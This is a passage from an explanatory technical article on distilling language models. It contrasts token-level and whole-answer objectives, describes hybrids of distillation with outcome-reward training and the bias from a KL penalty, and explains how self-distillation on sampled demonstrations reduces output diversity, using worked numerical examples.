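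The two objectives agree if the student can copy a single teacher exactly, but they can differ if it learns from several teachers at once. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works out this case. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. After A, they agree about what comes next. After B, there are two possible continuations, to which one teacher gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Under the local objective, the student should choose A 50% of the time. The objective over whole answers weights each first token by a factor for what follows, which is 1 for A and $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$ for B, so the student should choose A 62.5% of the time.

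Neither objective is the task reward. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the teacher gives the right one 30% of the time. Distillation improves a student that is right 10% of the time but worsens one that is right half the time. Shen and colleagues classify pure distillation as replacing the expected-reward objective, and hybrids with GRPO as keeping it and using the teacher as an additional signal. A hybrid can use the teacher in the ratios that correct for reusing old samples, in the advantages, in a distillation term within the training average, or in a separate penalty.

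Keeping the outcome reward in the objective does not by itself make the gradient unbiased. If the trainer maximises the outcome reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, the best policy is proportional to

$$q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

With the teacher above, the student ends up right 54% of the time if $\beta = 1$, 76% if $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% if $\beta = 0.1$. The teacher's influence disappears only as $\beta$ goes to zero. A control variate, such as the one Pan and colleagues built from a critic's advantages, avoids this influence by adding back the average of what it subtracts.

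Zhang also describes hybrids that use the outcome to decide when the teacher's advice counts, for example by weighting it differently on correct and incorrect answers. Another difficulty is that a negative reward discourages a token without indicating what the student should write instead. Some methods therefore switch to matching the teacher's probabilities for several possible tokens wherever the sampled token scores badly.

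### When the model is its own teacher

The teacher can also be the same model with more information in its prompt, such as the correct answer, the output of a tool or a worked solution. In this self-distillation, the student learns to match the informed copy's probabilities without seeing the extra information. The gradient again follows the divergence from a teacher. Zhang warns that some of the informed copy's advantage may be impossible to pass on. For example, a copy with the answer in its prompt may assign a high probability to writing it down at once, which the student could imitate only by guessing.

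*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds another side effect when the extra information is an example solution produced by the model itself: the student shifts towards solutions that are already common. Suppose the model solves a problem by method X 80% of the time and by method Y 20%, both methods are correct, and seeing an example of either one multiplies the odds of using it by 9. The examples come from the model, so 80% of them show X. Averaged over the examples, the reverse KL divergence is smallest when the odds of X are $4 \times 9^{0.8-0.2} \approx 15$, so the student uses X 94% of the time. A second round with new examples raises this to 99%. The teacher's score for each token also leaves out the token's effect on the rest of the answer, so the same preference operates at every token. An outcome reward would give X and Y the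 same score, so on average it would not push the student away from either.
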